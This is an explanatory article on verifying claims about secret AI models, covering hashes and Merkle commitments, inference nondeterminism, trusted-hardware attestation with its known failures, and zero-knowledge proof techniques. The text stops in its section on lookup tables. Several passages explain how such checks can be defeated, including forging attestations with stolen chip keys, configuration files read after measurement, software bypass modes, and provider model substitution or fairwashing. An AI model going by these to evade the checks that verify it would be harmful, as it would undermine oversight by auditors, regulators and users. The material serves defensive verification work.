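# Trusted hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and multiparty computation for verifying claims about AI models

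## What has to be proved about an AI model, and to whom

A large language model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and software that combines them with a user's text to produce an answer. Training sets the weights, and running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Most companies that build the strongest models keep the weights secret and run the models on servers, so a customer sends text over the internet and gets text back. Anything else the customer knows, such as which model answered, how it scored on tests or how the company trained it, comes from the company's own statements.

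Verifying a claim about a model means giving an outsider better grounds for believing it. This is hard to do without handing over the weights. The three main tools for verifying claims without revealing the weights are trusted hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation.

Suppose an auditor tests a model with secret weights for dangerous abilities in March and publishes a favourable report. In June, a user who chose the model because of that report submits a question and gets an answer. The tools have to let the user check whether the model tested in March wrote that answer. The unchanged name on the website doesn't prove this, because the developer can attach that name to any file.

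Developers and hosting companies have commercial reasons to change which model they run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises Llama-3.1-405B, an expensive model with 405 billion weights, but serves the 70-billion-weight version or a copy with coarsely rounded weights. A provider might also reroute requests to another variant when traffic is heavy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions fairwashing, in which a provider deceives an auditor by showing it an unbiased model while serving a biased one to everybody else.

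In a milder case, from April 2025, Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes on pairs of answers, came from a different version than the standard release. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that LMArena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. The entry's name included the word "Experimental", so Meta had not hidden the difference altogether.

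The user could try to detect a switch by studying the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that detects when a provider sends only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. The test has to avoid flagging honest providers, who may also alter the text through hidden instructions or through settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Such settings shift the whole batch of responses, whereas a substitute model adds individual responses that look improbable for the advertised model. But the test needs the advertised model's probabilities to identify those responses, and if the weights are secret, the developer controls access to those probabilities.

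### The parties

The developer trains the model and owns the weights. The data-centre operator owns the machines, and may be the developer or a cloud company that rents them out. An auditor tests the model, a user relies on its answers, and a regulator wants to know whether the developer obeyed the law. A rival state is also involved when two governments agree to limit what they build but don't trust each other to comply.

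Computer scientists call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. One company can hold both roles. A developer that rents machines is a prover to its users and a verifier of the cloud company, since it wants to know that the cloud company runs its weights unaltered and does not copy them. In a treaty, the prover may be a government. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suppose that such a government would constrain the private companies on its territory, and that the verifier could be another government's agency or a third party modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

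### Four claims

The narrowest claim, called the output claim here, is that a particular model produced a particular output, whether or not that output is true or wise. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states it precisely. Given weights θ* that the developer has already fixed, an input x and an output y, the verifier must be able to establish that y came from passing x through every layer of the model with θ*.

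A score claim is a claim that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that outsiders must take closed models' results "at face value". A score depends on many output claims, a set of questions and a grading rule, and any of these can be wrong. Even a true score claim can mislead, for example if a developer runs the test ten times and reports only the best run.

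The training claim is that the developer made this model with this data, this code and this amount of compute. Jin and colleagues formalise a version of this claim for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a customer's data. The verifier starts from known weights θ₀, a dataset and a list of settings, and must establish that T training steps from these lead to the final weights θ_T. They also require a check on inference, because a provider that trained the model faithfully may still serve a different one afterwards.

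The last claim is completeness, that the developer ran nothing else. Unlike the other claims, it can't be proved by evidence about one computation, however strong, because that evidence doesn't show what other chips were doing. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the problem into accounting for all use of known data centres and establishing that nobody has hidden others. They consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, partly because policing smaller amounts would require intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware.

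Their full framework, which they adapted from one the IAEA uses, groups much the same claims slightly differently. The output and training claims form one subgoal, since both concern whether a declared result came from the declared computation. If every declared use complies with the rules and no undeclared use exists, every use complies. Because that conclusion depends on every check, a government that wants to break the rules needs to defeat only the weakest one.

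The user in June needs a score claim about the model in March, an output claim about the answer in June, and some assurance that both claims concern the same weights. The user does not need the completeness claim.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity means that the computation was the one claimed. Confidentiality means that weights, prompts or test data stay hidden from those not entitled to see them. People often want both, but the June answer can have either one without the other.

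A developer can record the intermediate numbers of a model's calculation and let the user inspect a random few, along with the weights that produced them. Anchuri and colleagues propose a check of this sort, which gives the user evidence of integrity but, as they acknowledge, also leaks pieces of the model. Alternatively, the model can run inside a sealed area of a chip, which keeps the prompt hidden from the operator. But Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference on such hardware, points out that the chip's standard report covers the software present at start-up, and the weights are loaded from disk later. Without a further check, the wrong model could answer the prompt even though the prompt stayed private.

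A confidentiality requirement also has to specify who must not see the information. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a funding agency that scores applications with an AI model. Applicants must not see the weights or the scoring rubric, because they could tailor their applications to them. If the agency uses an outside company's model, the company wants to keep its weights from others, and the agency may not want to send its rubric to the company's servers. A method that protects secrets between one user and one provider does not meet all of these requirements.

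### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

To say that the March and June models are the same, the parties need a way to refer to a secret file, and a hash function provides one. It turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, like a fingerprint. According to *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, it should be infeasible with an approved function to find an input that yields a given hash, or to find two different inputs that yield the same hash.

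A developer that publishes a hash of its model's weights has made a commitment, a short public value that fixes the weights without revealing them. A commitment is binding if no one with realistic computing power can produce two different models that share it, except with negligible probability.

If the developer hashed the file in one piece, they would have to show all of it to prove anything about any part. A Merkle tree avoids this. For example, a model might have only four blocks of weights, W1 to W4.

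1. The developer hashes each block and gets h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. It hashes h1 and h2 together into h12, and h3 and h4 together into h34.
3. It hashes h12 and h34 together into a single value, the root, and publishes the root.

Later a verifier asks to see the third block. The developer sends W3, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes W3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. If the developer had changed even one weight in W3, the result would not match the root. The verifier sees only hashes of the other three blocks.

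Those hashes hide a block only from people who cannot guess its contents. If the secret model were an exact copy of a public one, anyone could hash the public file and recognise the root. Mixing a secret random number into each block before hashing prevents this.

The method scales well. Tinfoil describes a model with 140 gigabytes of weights, cut into about 34 million blocks of 4 kilobytes, whose root takes up 32 bytes. If the tree joins hashes in pairs, checking one block against the root takes 26 additional hashes, which total less than a kilobyte. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes that developers also use trees to commit to their training data, so that they can later prove that a given document was or was not in it.

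What goes into the tree matters. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with secret tampering, recommends periodic checks that the models in service match reference hashes. It also notes that an attacker might swap the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider puts before every conversation. A user could then get quite different behaviour from identical weights, and a hash of the weights alone would not reveal the change.

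A larger gap is that a commitment fixes a file but doesn't prove which file was run. The developer can publish a root in March, display the same root in June, and run a different file both times. Most verification techniques exist to tie a particular computation to a particular commitment.

### Why running the model again may not settle it

The obvious way to establish that link is to repeat the computation. Someone with access to the committed weights reruns the June question and compares the answers. Even if the developer allows this, the answers may differ without anyone having been dishonest.

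The reason is that computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed count of significant digits, and round after every step, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right. It gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which eight numbers whose true sum is zero produced 102 different totals when added in 10,000 shuffled orders.

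A language model performs enormous numbers of such additions, and their order varies mainly because of other people's traffic. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. Many engineers instead blame a race among the processor's cores, in which whichever finishes first adds its part first. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found this explanation largely mistaken for language models, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gave exactly the same result each time. Results also depend on the hardware. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), software libraries choose different routines for different chips, and successive generations of Nvidia's chips round differently inside their matrix units, in ways that the official documentation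 does not describe.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with the random choices fixed in advance. The runs still diverged, though only at a few positions in the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that higher numerical precision can reduce such differences but isn't guaranteed to remove them.

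A hash of recomputed results is fragile, because one changed digit gives an entirely different hash. Jin and colleagues therefore require an exact match for stored data, such as weights, but accept recomputed numbers within a tolerance. A tolerance wide enough for legitimate differences between chips also gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a verifier can instead rerun the model and require identical results if the model, software and type of chip are all fixed and the software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *DiFR* expects statistical comparison to remain necessary for providers with mixed hardware and their own software, who do not meet these conditions.

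### Trust assumptions

Every check relies on trust assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for the result to mean anything but that the verifier does not check. Jin and colleagues assume that the provider publishes the hash of the original model and that the cloud platform offers secure hardware. They exclude attacks on that hardware or on the hash function from their analysis. If one of those attacks succeeds, a passed check provides little assurance.

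The three main mechanisms rest on different assumptions. In trusted execution, the model runs in a hardware-isolated area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the chip signs a statement about the code loaded there. That statement is only as reliable as the chip's vendor is honest and competent. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover supplies mathematical evidence that the weights it committed to produced a given answer, without revealing anything else about those weights. Generating the proof takes far more computation than generating the answer, and its security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), several parties calculate the answer together while each holds only random-looking shares of the secret inputs. The inputs stay secret unless too many of the parties collude.

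Which assumption is acceptable depends on who is asking. The user in June would probably accept a large chipmaker's signature, but a government that suspects the chipmaker of helping a rival's intelligence service would not. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification built into AI chips.

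## Trusted execution: what a chip's signature proves

The user in June would probably accept the chipmaker's signature, which a processor in the data centre produces before the question arrives. The signature covers little more than hashes of the software that the machine has loaded, and it doesn't cover the question or the answer. Whether it is evidence about the answer depends on what was hashed and on what the software does afterwards.

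The software runs in a TEE. On large servers this is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and neither the server's main operating system nor the hypervisor, the program that starts and stops virtual machines, ever has the key. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes remote attestation as how a prover convinces a verifier that a specific program is running inside a genuine TEE. Nobody has to repeat the calculation, so the rounding differences that complicate re-execution do not arise.

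### From start-up to answer

Suppose the developer serves the March model from a confidential virtual machine. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the first software it loads, the firmware, and stores the result in a register that ordinary software cannot overwrite. The firmware hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the program that serves the model. Each new hash enters a register by a fixed rule:

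new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. Later software can add to the record but cannot remove anything from it. To hide a malicious component, an attacker would have to find an input that brings the register to the value honest software produces, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. Engineers call the final values the measurement.

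The software inside the TEE then generates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone may see the public key and use it to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in protected memory, can decrypt it. The software hands the public key to the chip, and the chip signs a statement. Duddu and He write the basic form as

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(Code), nonce)

where sk is a secret signing key that the hardware protects and the nonce is a random number that the user's app has just sent. The nonce proves that the signature is new, so nobody can pass off an old one. For private conversations the signed data also has to include the fresh public key, or a hash of it.

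The user's app checks the signature against a chain of certificates. The vendor signs the chip's certificate, and the chain ends in a root key that the app already has. The app also compares the measurement with an expected value, which usually comes from published source code that anyone can build and hash.

If everything matches, the app encrypts the question to the fresh public key, so the operator can't read it while relaying it. The software decrypts the question, runs the model and sends the answer back through the same encrypted channel. Because the chip signed that channel's key together with the measurement, the user knows that the measured software sent the answer. The owner of the weights can use the same process to send the software a key that decrypts them, which hides the weights from the operator too.

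Someone who receives the text from the user does not know this. To convince outsiders, the software would have to sign the question and answer together, using a key that the chip's statement also covers. In either case, the chip signs a description of a program and does not check the answer, so the signature stays valid even if the program has a flaw.

### Weights, settings and other things a measurement can miss

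Measuring only the code leaves the gap that Tinfoil described, because the program loads the weights from disk later. To close it, the developer puts a Merkle root of the weights into the start-up configuration that the chip measures, and the measured operating system checks every block against the root as it reads the file. A different model would then either change the measurement or fail to load. The user in June also needs to know that the root matches the one from March, so the auditor has to publish it with the report. The system prompt and the settings for choosing words have to be measured and published in the same way.

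An audit of a system at Meta found other inputs that the measurement missed. Meta built the system with AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's confidential GPUs so that WhatsApp could offer AI summaries of encrypted messages without Meta being able to read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of high severity, that the security firm found before the launch. In one case, the machine read a configuration file after the measurement was complete. A malicious insider could have used the file to load code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have passed. The measurement also left out the tables that list the machine's hardware for the operating system, so a hypervisor could have added fake devices with access to protected memory.

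The checking had two other faults. The WhatsApp client accepted the firmware's own report of its patch level instead of the level in AMD's signed certificate, so an old and vulnerable version could have passed as a new one. The signed statement also lacked a nonce from the client, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have replayed its statement indefinitely from a server anywhere in the world.

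Meta resolved 16 of the issues fully and four in part, and gave reasons for leaving the remaining eight, all minor. Trail of Bits sees the faults as gaps in deployment rather than flaws in the idea of a TEE, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Phala, a company with long experience of TEEs, had a related problem that year. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a fault in the interface through which customers manage their confidential virtual machines. In June an attacker used the fault to add a script that ran before launch on some of those machines. The script may have read secrets that the machines decrypted at start-up.

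### Extending the protection to GPUs

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so a TEE that covered only the main processor would have to send them weights and prompts unprotected. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Nvidia's confidential mode works with Intel's TDX on a server with eight B200 chips. Each GPU starts in a confidential state and signs its own report. The user checks Intel's statement about the virtual machine and Nvidia's statement about the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after the certificate chain has passed verification.

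From then on, the system encrypts data travelling between the processor and GPU, and the commands sent to the GPU. If a model is spread over several GPUs, they encrypt the traffic between them. Nvidia also turns off detailed timing and profiling tools in this mode, because precise timings can leak secrets.

A user of such a server relies on both Intel and Nvidia. The prompt passes through both companies' chips, so a failure at either one exposes it, and relying on two vendors is no safer than relying on one. The dependence would be reduced only if one vendor's hardware checked another's.

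### What confidential mode costs

In confidential mode, the GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) gives a reason: GPUs have no encrypted memory on the critical path of the calculation. Most of the slowdown occurs where data or commands cross between chips. The usual measure of the slowdown is the drop in tokens (words or parts of words) produced per second when confidential mode is on.

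*Confidential LLM Inference* measured a performance loss of less than 10% for Llama2 7B on one H100 NVL, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. Each step has a roughly fixed overhead for issuing commands and moving data, which a larger batch spreads over more useful work. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured a larger loss on one H100 in Google's cloud, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Confidential mode cut Mistral-7B's throughput from 1,459 tokens per second to 1,239 at ten requests a second, a loss of 15%. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 17% at five requests a second. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential speed instead of the normal one. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. The larger model reached its maximum throughput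 at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in normal mode. An operator who tests only under light load may therefore buy too few machines.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, traced the source of the slowdown, which Wang and colleagues had not done. They compared runs on a single server with confidential mode on and off, and found that the mode adds about 12 microseconds to every GPU command. The widely used serving program vLLM issues about 185 commands to produce one token for each request in a batch. With Qwen3.5-9B and a batch of eight, the delay added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single command removes most of the delay. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

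A second software problem caused an even larger slowdown. On one B200, confidential mode cut Qwen3-8B's throughput by between 34% and 39% because the GPU had to wait while each token was copied back to the main processor. After Asad and Grunseid moved this copying into the background, Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% at up to 32 simultaneous requests. An operator who measures a loss of a third is therefore probably using unsuitable software.

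Encrypting traffic between GPUs lowers the bandwidth of those links by roughly 10% to 18%, and software cannot remove this loss. The effect on throughput depends on the workload. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 3% of its throughput when generating answers of 2,048 tokens and 14% with answers of 256. The GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, so a longer answer spreads the overhead over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss on long answers and kept 94% of the throughput.

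Training involves more of this traffic. On eight B200s, a training step took 13% longer for a conventional model with 41 billion weights and 11% longer for a model with about 43 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token. The conventional model's slowdown rose to 24% with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The paper's headline range of 10% to 13% excludes that result.

In the table, the H100 NVL result comes from *Confidential LLM Inference*, the other H100 results from Wang and colleagues, and the B200 results from Asad and Grunseid.

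| Hardware | Model | Load | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 NVL | Llama2 7B | various batch sizes | under 10% fewer tokens per second |
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15% fewer |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17% fewer |
| 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 64 simultaneous requests | 39% fewer |
| 1 B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | under 1% fewer |
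| 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 simultaneous requests, long answers | 1.5% fewer |
| 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 simultaneous requests, long answers | about 3% fewer |
| 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 simultaneous requests, short answers | 14% fewer |
| 8 B200 | 41 billion weights, 16-bit | training | 13% longer per step |
| 8 B200 | 41 billion weights, 8-bit | training | 24% longer per step |

None of these measurements covers training across many servers, which the largest models need. On the tested system, confidential mode blocks the direct route between a network card and a GPU's memory, so data has to pass through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how this affects performance. They expect TDISP, a new standard for attaching devices to confidential machines, to restore the direct route once hardware supports it.

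Even the worst of these figures is small compared with those for the cryptographic alternatives, which Duddu and He report can take hundreds of seconds per token. Speed is the main attraction of trusted hardware, but the user has to trust more things in exchange.

### What the user has to trust

The central assumption, as Duddu and He state it, is that all parties trust the hardware manufacturer and accept any attestation signed with its key. The manufacturer must therefore keep its keys secret and certify only genuine chips. It must also have designed the chip without deliberate or accidental weaknesses, and nobody may have altered the chip in the factory or during delivery. Outsiders have little chance of detecting such problems in a finished chip, and a sabotaged chip could still produce attestations with valid signatures.

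Firmware is easier to correct, because vendors issue patches, but a patch protects only users whose apps refuse the older versions. Cloud companies also add their own firmware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google builds the firmware for its confidential machines with proprietary tools, and that a request for a version outsiders could reproduce was unsuccessful. The user can see the hash of such firmware in the measurement but cannot match it to source code that anyone has read.

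Physical custody is a particular problem for claims about models. Chipmakers designed TEEs mainly to stop a host's software from reading what a customer runs on a rented machine. With an output claim, the developer is the prover and may own the building that houses the machine, which would give the party with the most reason to cheat unlimited, unsupervised physical access to the hardware.

An independent cloud company could act as custodian, but the chip's signature identifies only the chip, not its location. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement from Google for TDX or SEV-SNP machines. Academic researchers have tried to supply the missing endorsement with a formal scheme for proving that a program runs in a given data centre, and a project called Proof of Cloud has tried to do so with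 witnesses.

### What a stolen signing key allows

An app checks the signature σ using the vendor's certificates, the expected hash and its own nonce. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed this hash and nonce, but not that the holder was a chip or that the code ever ran.

Anyone who extracts the key can therefore forge statements on an ordinary computer. The forger takes the published hash of honest software, adds the nonce the user's app has just sent and a public key of their own, and signs. The statement passes the app's checks, so the app encrypts the question to the forger's key. With the extracted key, a dishonest developer could also run any model in June and sign a statement that contains the root from March.

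An attacker usually needs to steal only one chip's key, because most apps accept any genuine chip of the right type. The vendor can revoke that chip's certificate, but only after it learns of the theft. Theft of the vendor's root key would do far more harm, because the thief could certify chips that do not exist, and revoking the key would invalidate every genuine chip that depends on it. Apps can limit the harm from a single stolen key by accepting only chips on a list. Meta took a step in this direction after the WhatsApp audit by restricting which processors its system trusts and publishing the identities of authorised machines in external logs.

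In October 2025 researchers published two physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, on the connection between processor and memory. Manav's *When TEEs Fail Gracefully*, a post promoting the blockchain platform Oasis, reports that the attacks could extract attestation keys from SEV-SNP and from SGX, an older Intel technology, and that several blockchain projects, including Phala, released emergency updates. Trail of Bits also mentions published physical attacks on TDX. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand such attacks. That is a fair description, but RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. A verifier should give little weight to a signature from an affected chip if the prover could have opened the machine.

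### Two break-ins in November 2026

The attested software, the last item on the list of things to trust, caused trouble in services that already have paying users. Several companies sell "private inference", in which the customer's prompt travels encrypted to a TEE and only the code inside can read it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as providers that use TEEs to set themselves apart. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published papers on private inference before OpenAI said in November that it was testing it. Phala also uses the TEE as evidence that it keeps its promise not to retain customers' data.

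In November the security company Dragos reported that it had planted two million fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes months of prompt theft. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many such providers, responded by dropping three of them and removing 125 services from the list of those promising to keep no data (*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). It did not name the three, though it linked to an incident report by Phala. Miller says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

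The result was embarrassing for Phala, which sells only inference in TEEs. Miller says the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to get in through a system outside the TEE, in this case Phala's monitoring dashboard. Miller believes that a properly used TEE would have stopped the theft. The open-source developer Steve Phillips had already reported similar problems, in which Phala's real traffic passed through software left in a bypass mode. OpenRouter, which had supplied most of Phala's traffic at 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, has sent none since November 11.

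NEAR AI's TEE protection was switched on, but an attacker still managed to run malicious code between November 6 and 8 by combining two faults. The company ran SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, inside its TEE. One of SGLang's control functions can turn incoming data into running code, so operators are supposed to put it behind a password. According to Miller, NEAR AI never set one. The second fault, in the company's own proxy, let outside requests reach the control functions.

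NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) concedes that on November 8 the intruder could have watched that server process requests, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details of about 100 users and the chat histories of 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. The company says it has found no sign that anyone read stored private chats or uploaded files.

The hardware worked as intended. A user who checked the attestation before the attack would have correctly learned that the published software was running, but that software had a vulnerability. As NEAR AI explains in its report, confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from vulnerabilities in the software inside the protected environment.

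Three dropped providers, one of them a TEE service, are too small a sample to show that TEE services are less secure than others. Miller points out that TEE services are nonetheless overrepresented, since together they carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day. At the least, the label "private inference" did not show which providers had been careful.

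### Whether outsiders can find the faults

Defenders of these services reply that outsiders can discover their faults. NEAR AI says that its code, dependencies and configurations remain public so that anyone can verify what is running. Attestation lets an outsider do this by comparing the chip's measurement with the hash of the published code. Public logs keep the old certificates and code changes, so a later investigator can establish what ran on a given day. Customers of an ordinary provider have no comparable way to check and must wait for it to admit a problem.

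NEAR AI's case gives this argument some support. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked outside access to them. But teemoon acknowledges that it missed both steps of the attack, the function that could run code and the fault in the proxy. The control functions still had no password in November.

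A flaw in Venice's service went unnoticed for longer. Venice resells inference from TEE providers and advertises encryption all the way from the user to the protected machine. The machine has to encrypt each answer to the user's key, but that key travels outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could substitute another key and read the answers. A researcher who goes by KTibow reported this in November. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including Miller's, had missed it.

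Publishing the code lets outsiders inspect it, but few have a reason to do so carefully. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software beneath these services, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, which both NEAR AI and Phala build on. Miller also knows of no provider that pays rewards for reporting faults in its private inference.

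## Zero-knowledge proofs of model inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, the user in June can check an answer without relying on a chip, its vendor or the people who run the server. The developer sends the proof as a file with the answer, and the user's computer checks it against the question, the answer and the commitment to the March weights. If the check passes, the committed weights produce that answer, except with a tiny probability.

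Cryptographers want four properties from such a proof. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier. Soundness means a false claim passes only with a stated, very small probability. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the secret data beyond the truth of the claim, and succinctness means checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation. A zkSNARK has all four properties and consists of a single message from the prover.

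### Freivalds' check

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product without repeating it. Suppose the prover claims that AB = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it.

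1. Br = (5·1 + 6·2, 7·1 + 8·2) = (17, 23)
2. A(Br) = (1·17 + 2·23, 3·17 + 4·23) = (63, 143)
3. Cr = (19·1 + 22·2, 43·1 + 50·2) = (63, 143)

The results match. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50 in the last entry of C, Cr would have been (63, 145), and the verifier would have noticed. The check saves no work on matrices this small. For two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices, though, multiplying them the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million.

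The prover must fix C before learning r. A prover who knew r was (1, 2) could change 43 to 45 and 50 to 49, and the second entry of Cr would still be 143. If the verifier draws each entry of r from p possible values after seeing C, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. This is because the errors in a wrong row would have to cancel when weighted by r, and once the other entries of r are set, only one value of the remaining entry makes them cancel.

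That bound holds in a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results that reach p wrap around to 0, so with p = 7, the sum of 5 and 4 is 2. Proofs use a finite field because its arithmetic involves no rounding, so the model must first be converted into a function on whole numbers.

### Turning the model into equations

The provider replaces the weights and all intermediate values with integers and defines every operation so that it has exactly one correct result. While this integer version runs, the provider records the inputs and outputs of each operation. The verifier needs equations that the record satisfies only if every operation was computed correctly.

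A matrix product is already such an equation, but rounding has to be rewritten as one. Suppose the model divides 143 by 8 and drops the remainder. The prover supplies the quotient 17 and the remainder 7, and the equation is 143 = 8·17 + 7. The proof must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 7, because otherwise a dishonest prover could claim a quotient of 16 and a remainder of 15.

Wrapping around gives the prover another way to cheat. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai that does arithmetic modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion, so each number fits in one machine word and the prover runs fast. Modulo p, 10 and p + 10 are the same number, so an equation can hold even though it is false for ordinary integers. Solberg therefore bounds every operation so that both sides of each equation stay below p. Systems with larger fields, such as zkLLM,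 have room for any intermediate value, but their arithmetic is slower.

### Sumcheck and polynomial commitments

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to read A, B and C in full. For a secret model, this would reveal the weights in B and the intermediate values in A and C, from which someone might reconstruct the weights. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from around 1990, reduces a claim about whole matrices to a claim about a single number computed from each.

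The prover treats each matrix as a polynomial, so that row and column numbers can take any value in the field. If the two rows of A are numbered 0 and 1, a straight line through them continues to a "row 2", which equals −1 times row 0 plus 2 times row 1, or (5, 6). In the same way, "column 3" of B is −2 times column 0 plus 3 times column 1, or (8, 10). If C = AB, extending C to row 2 and column 3 must give 5·8 + 6·10 = 100, and it does.

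Suppose the verifier randomly picks row 2 and column 3. The claim to check is that multiplying the matching entries of the lists (5, 6) and (8, 10) and adding the products gives 100.

1. The prover draws a line through each list, a(k) = 5 + k and b(k) = 8 + 2k, and sends their product, g(k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
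4. The prover must now show that a(4) times b(4) is 144. The true values are 9 and 16.

If the prover replaced 50 with 51, the extended value of C would be 106, so the prover would have to send a different g whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the probability that a random k fails to expose the false one is at most 2/p.

For larger matrices, the prover and verifier write k in binary and remove one digit per round, so lists with 4,096 entries take 12 rounds.

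The verifier still has to check the numbers 9 and 16. The 9 comes from A, which is usually the output of an earlier step in the model, so it becomes the claim for the next sumcheck. The verifier works backwards in this way from the model's answer back to the question. The 16 comes from the weights, and the prover has to show that it agrees with the published commitment.

An ordinary Merkle tree can't do this, because 16 is a mixture of all four entries of B rather than a single entry. A polynomial commitment solves this by fixing a whole polynomial and letting the prover prove its value at any point. In Solberg's version, the prover uses the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at twice as many points as there are weights, and puts the results into a Merkle tree. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than half the points. A prover who changed even one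 weight would therefore change more than half of the encoded values, which the verifier can detect by opening a random sample. A series of folding steps, each halving the list, connects the sample to the claimed value of 16.

However, opening samples reveals something about the weights. Solberg's system, Sable, does not hide them, and Solberg calculates that a customer could recover every weight from about 19,000 proofs. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. A zero-knowledge system prevents this leak by mixing random numbers into the encoded weights and the messages, so that what the verifier sees looks random.

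### Lookup tables

Some of a model's operations have no short equation, such as the exponential function in softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions. Since the inputs are now integers of limited size, the provider can fix a table that lists the correct output for each input. The prover then shows that every input-output pair in its record occurs in the table. Cryptographers call this a lookup argument.

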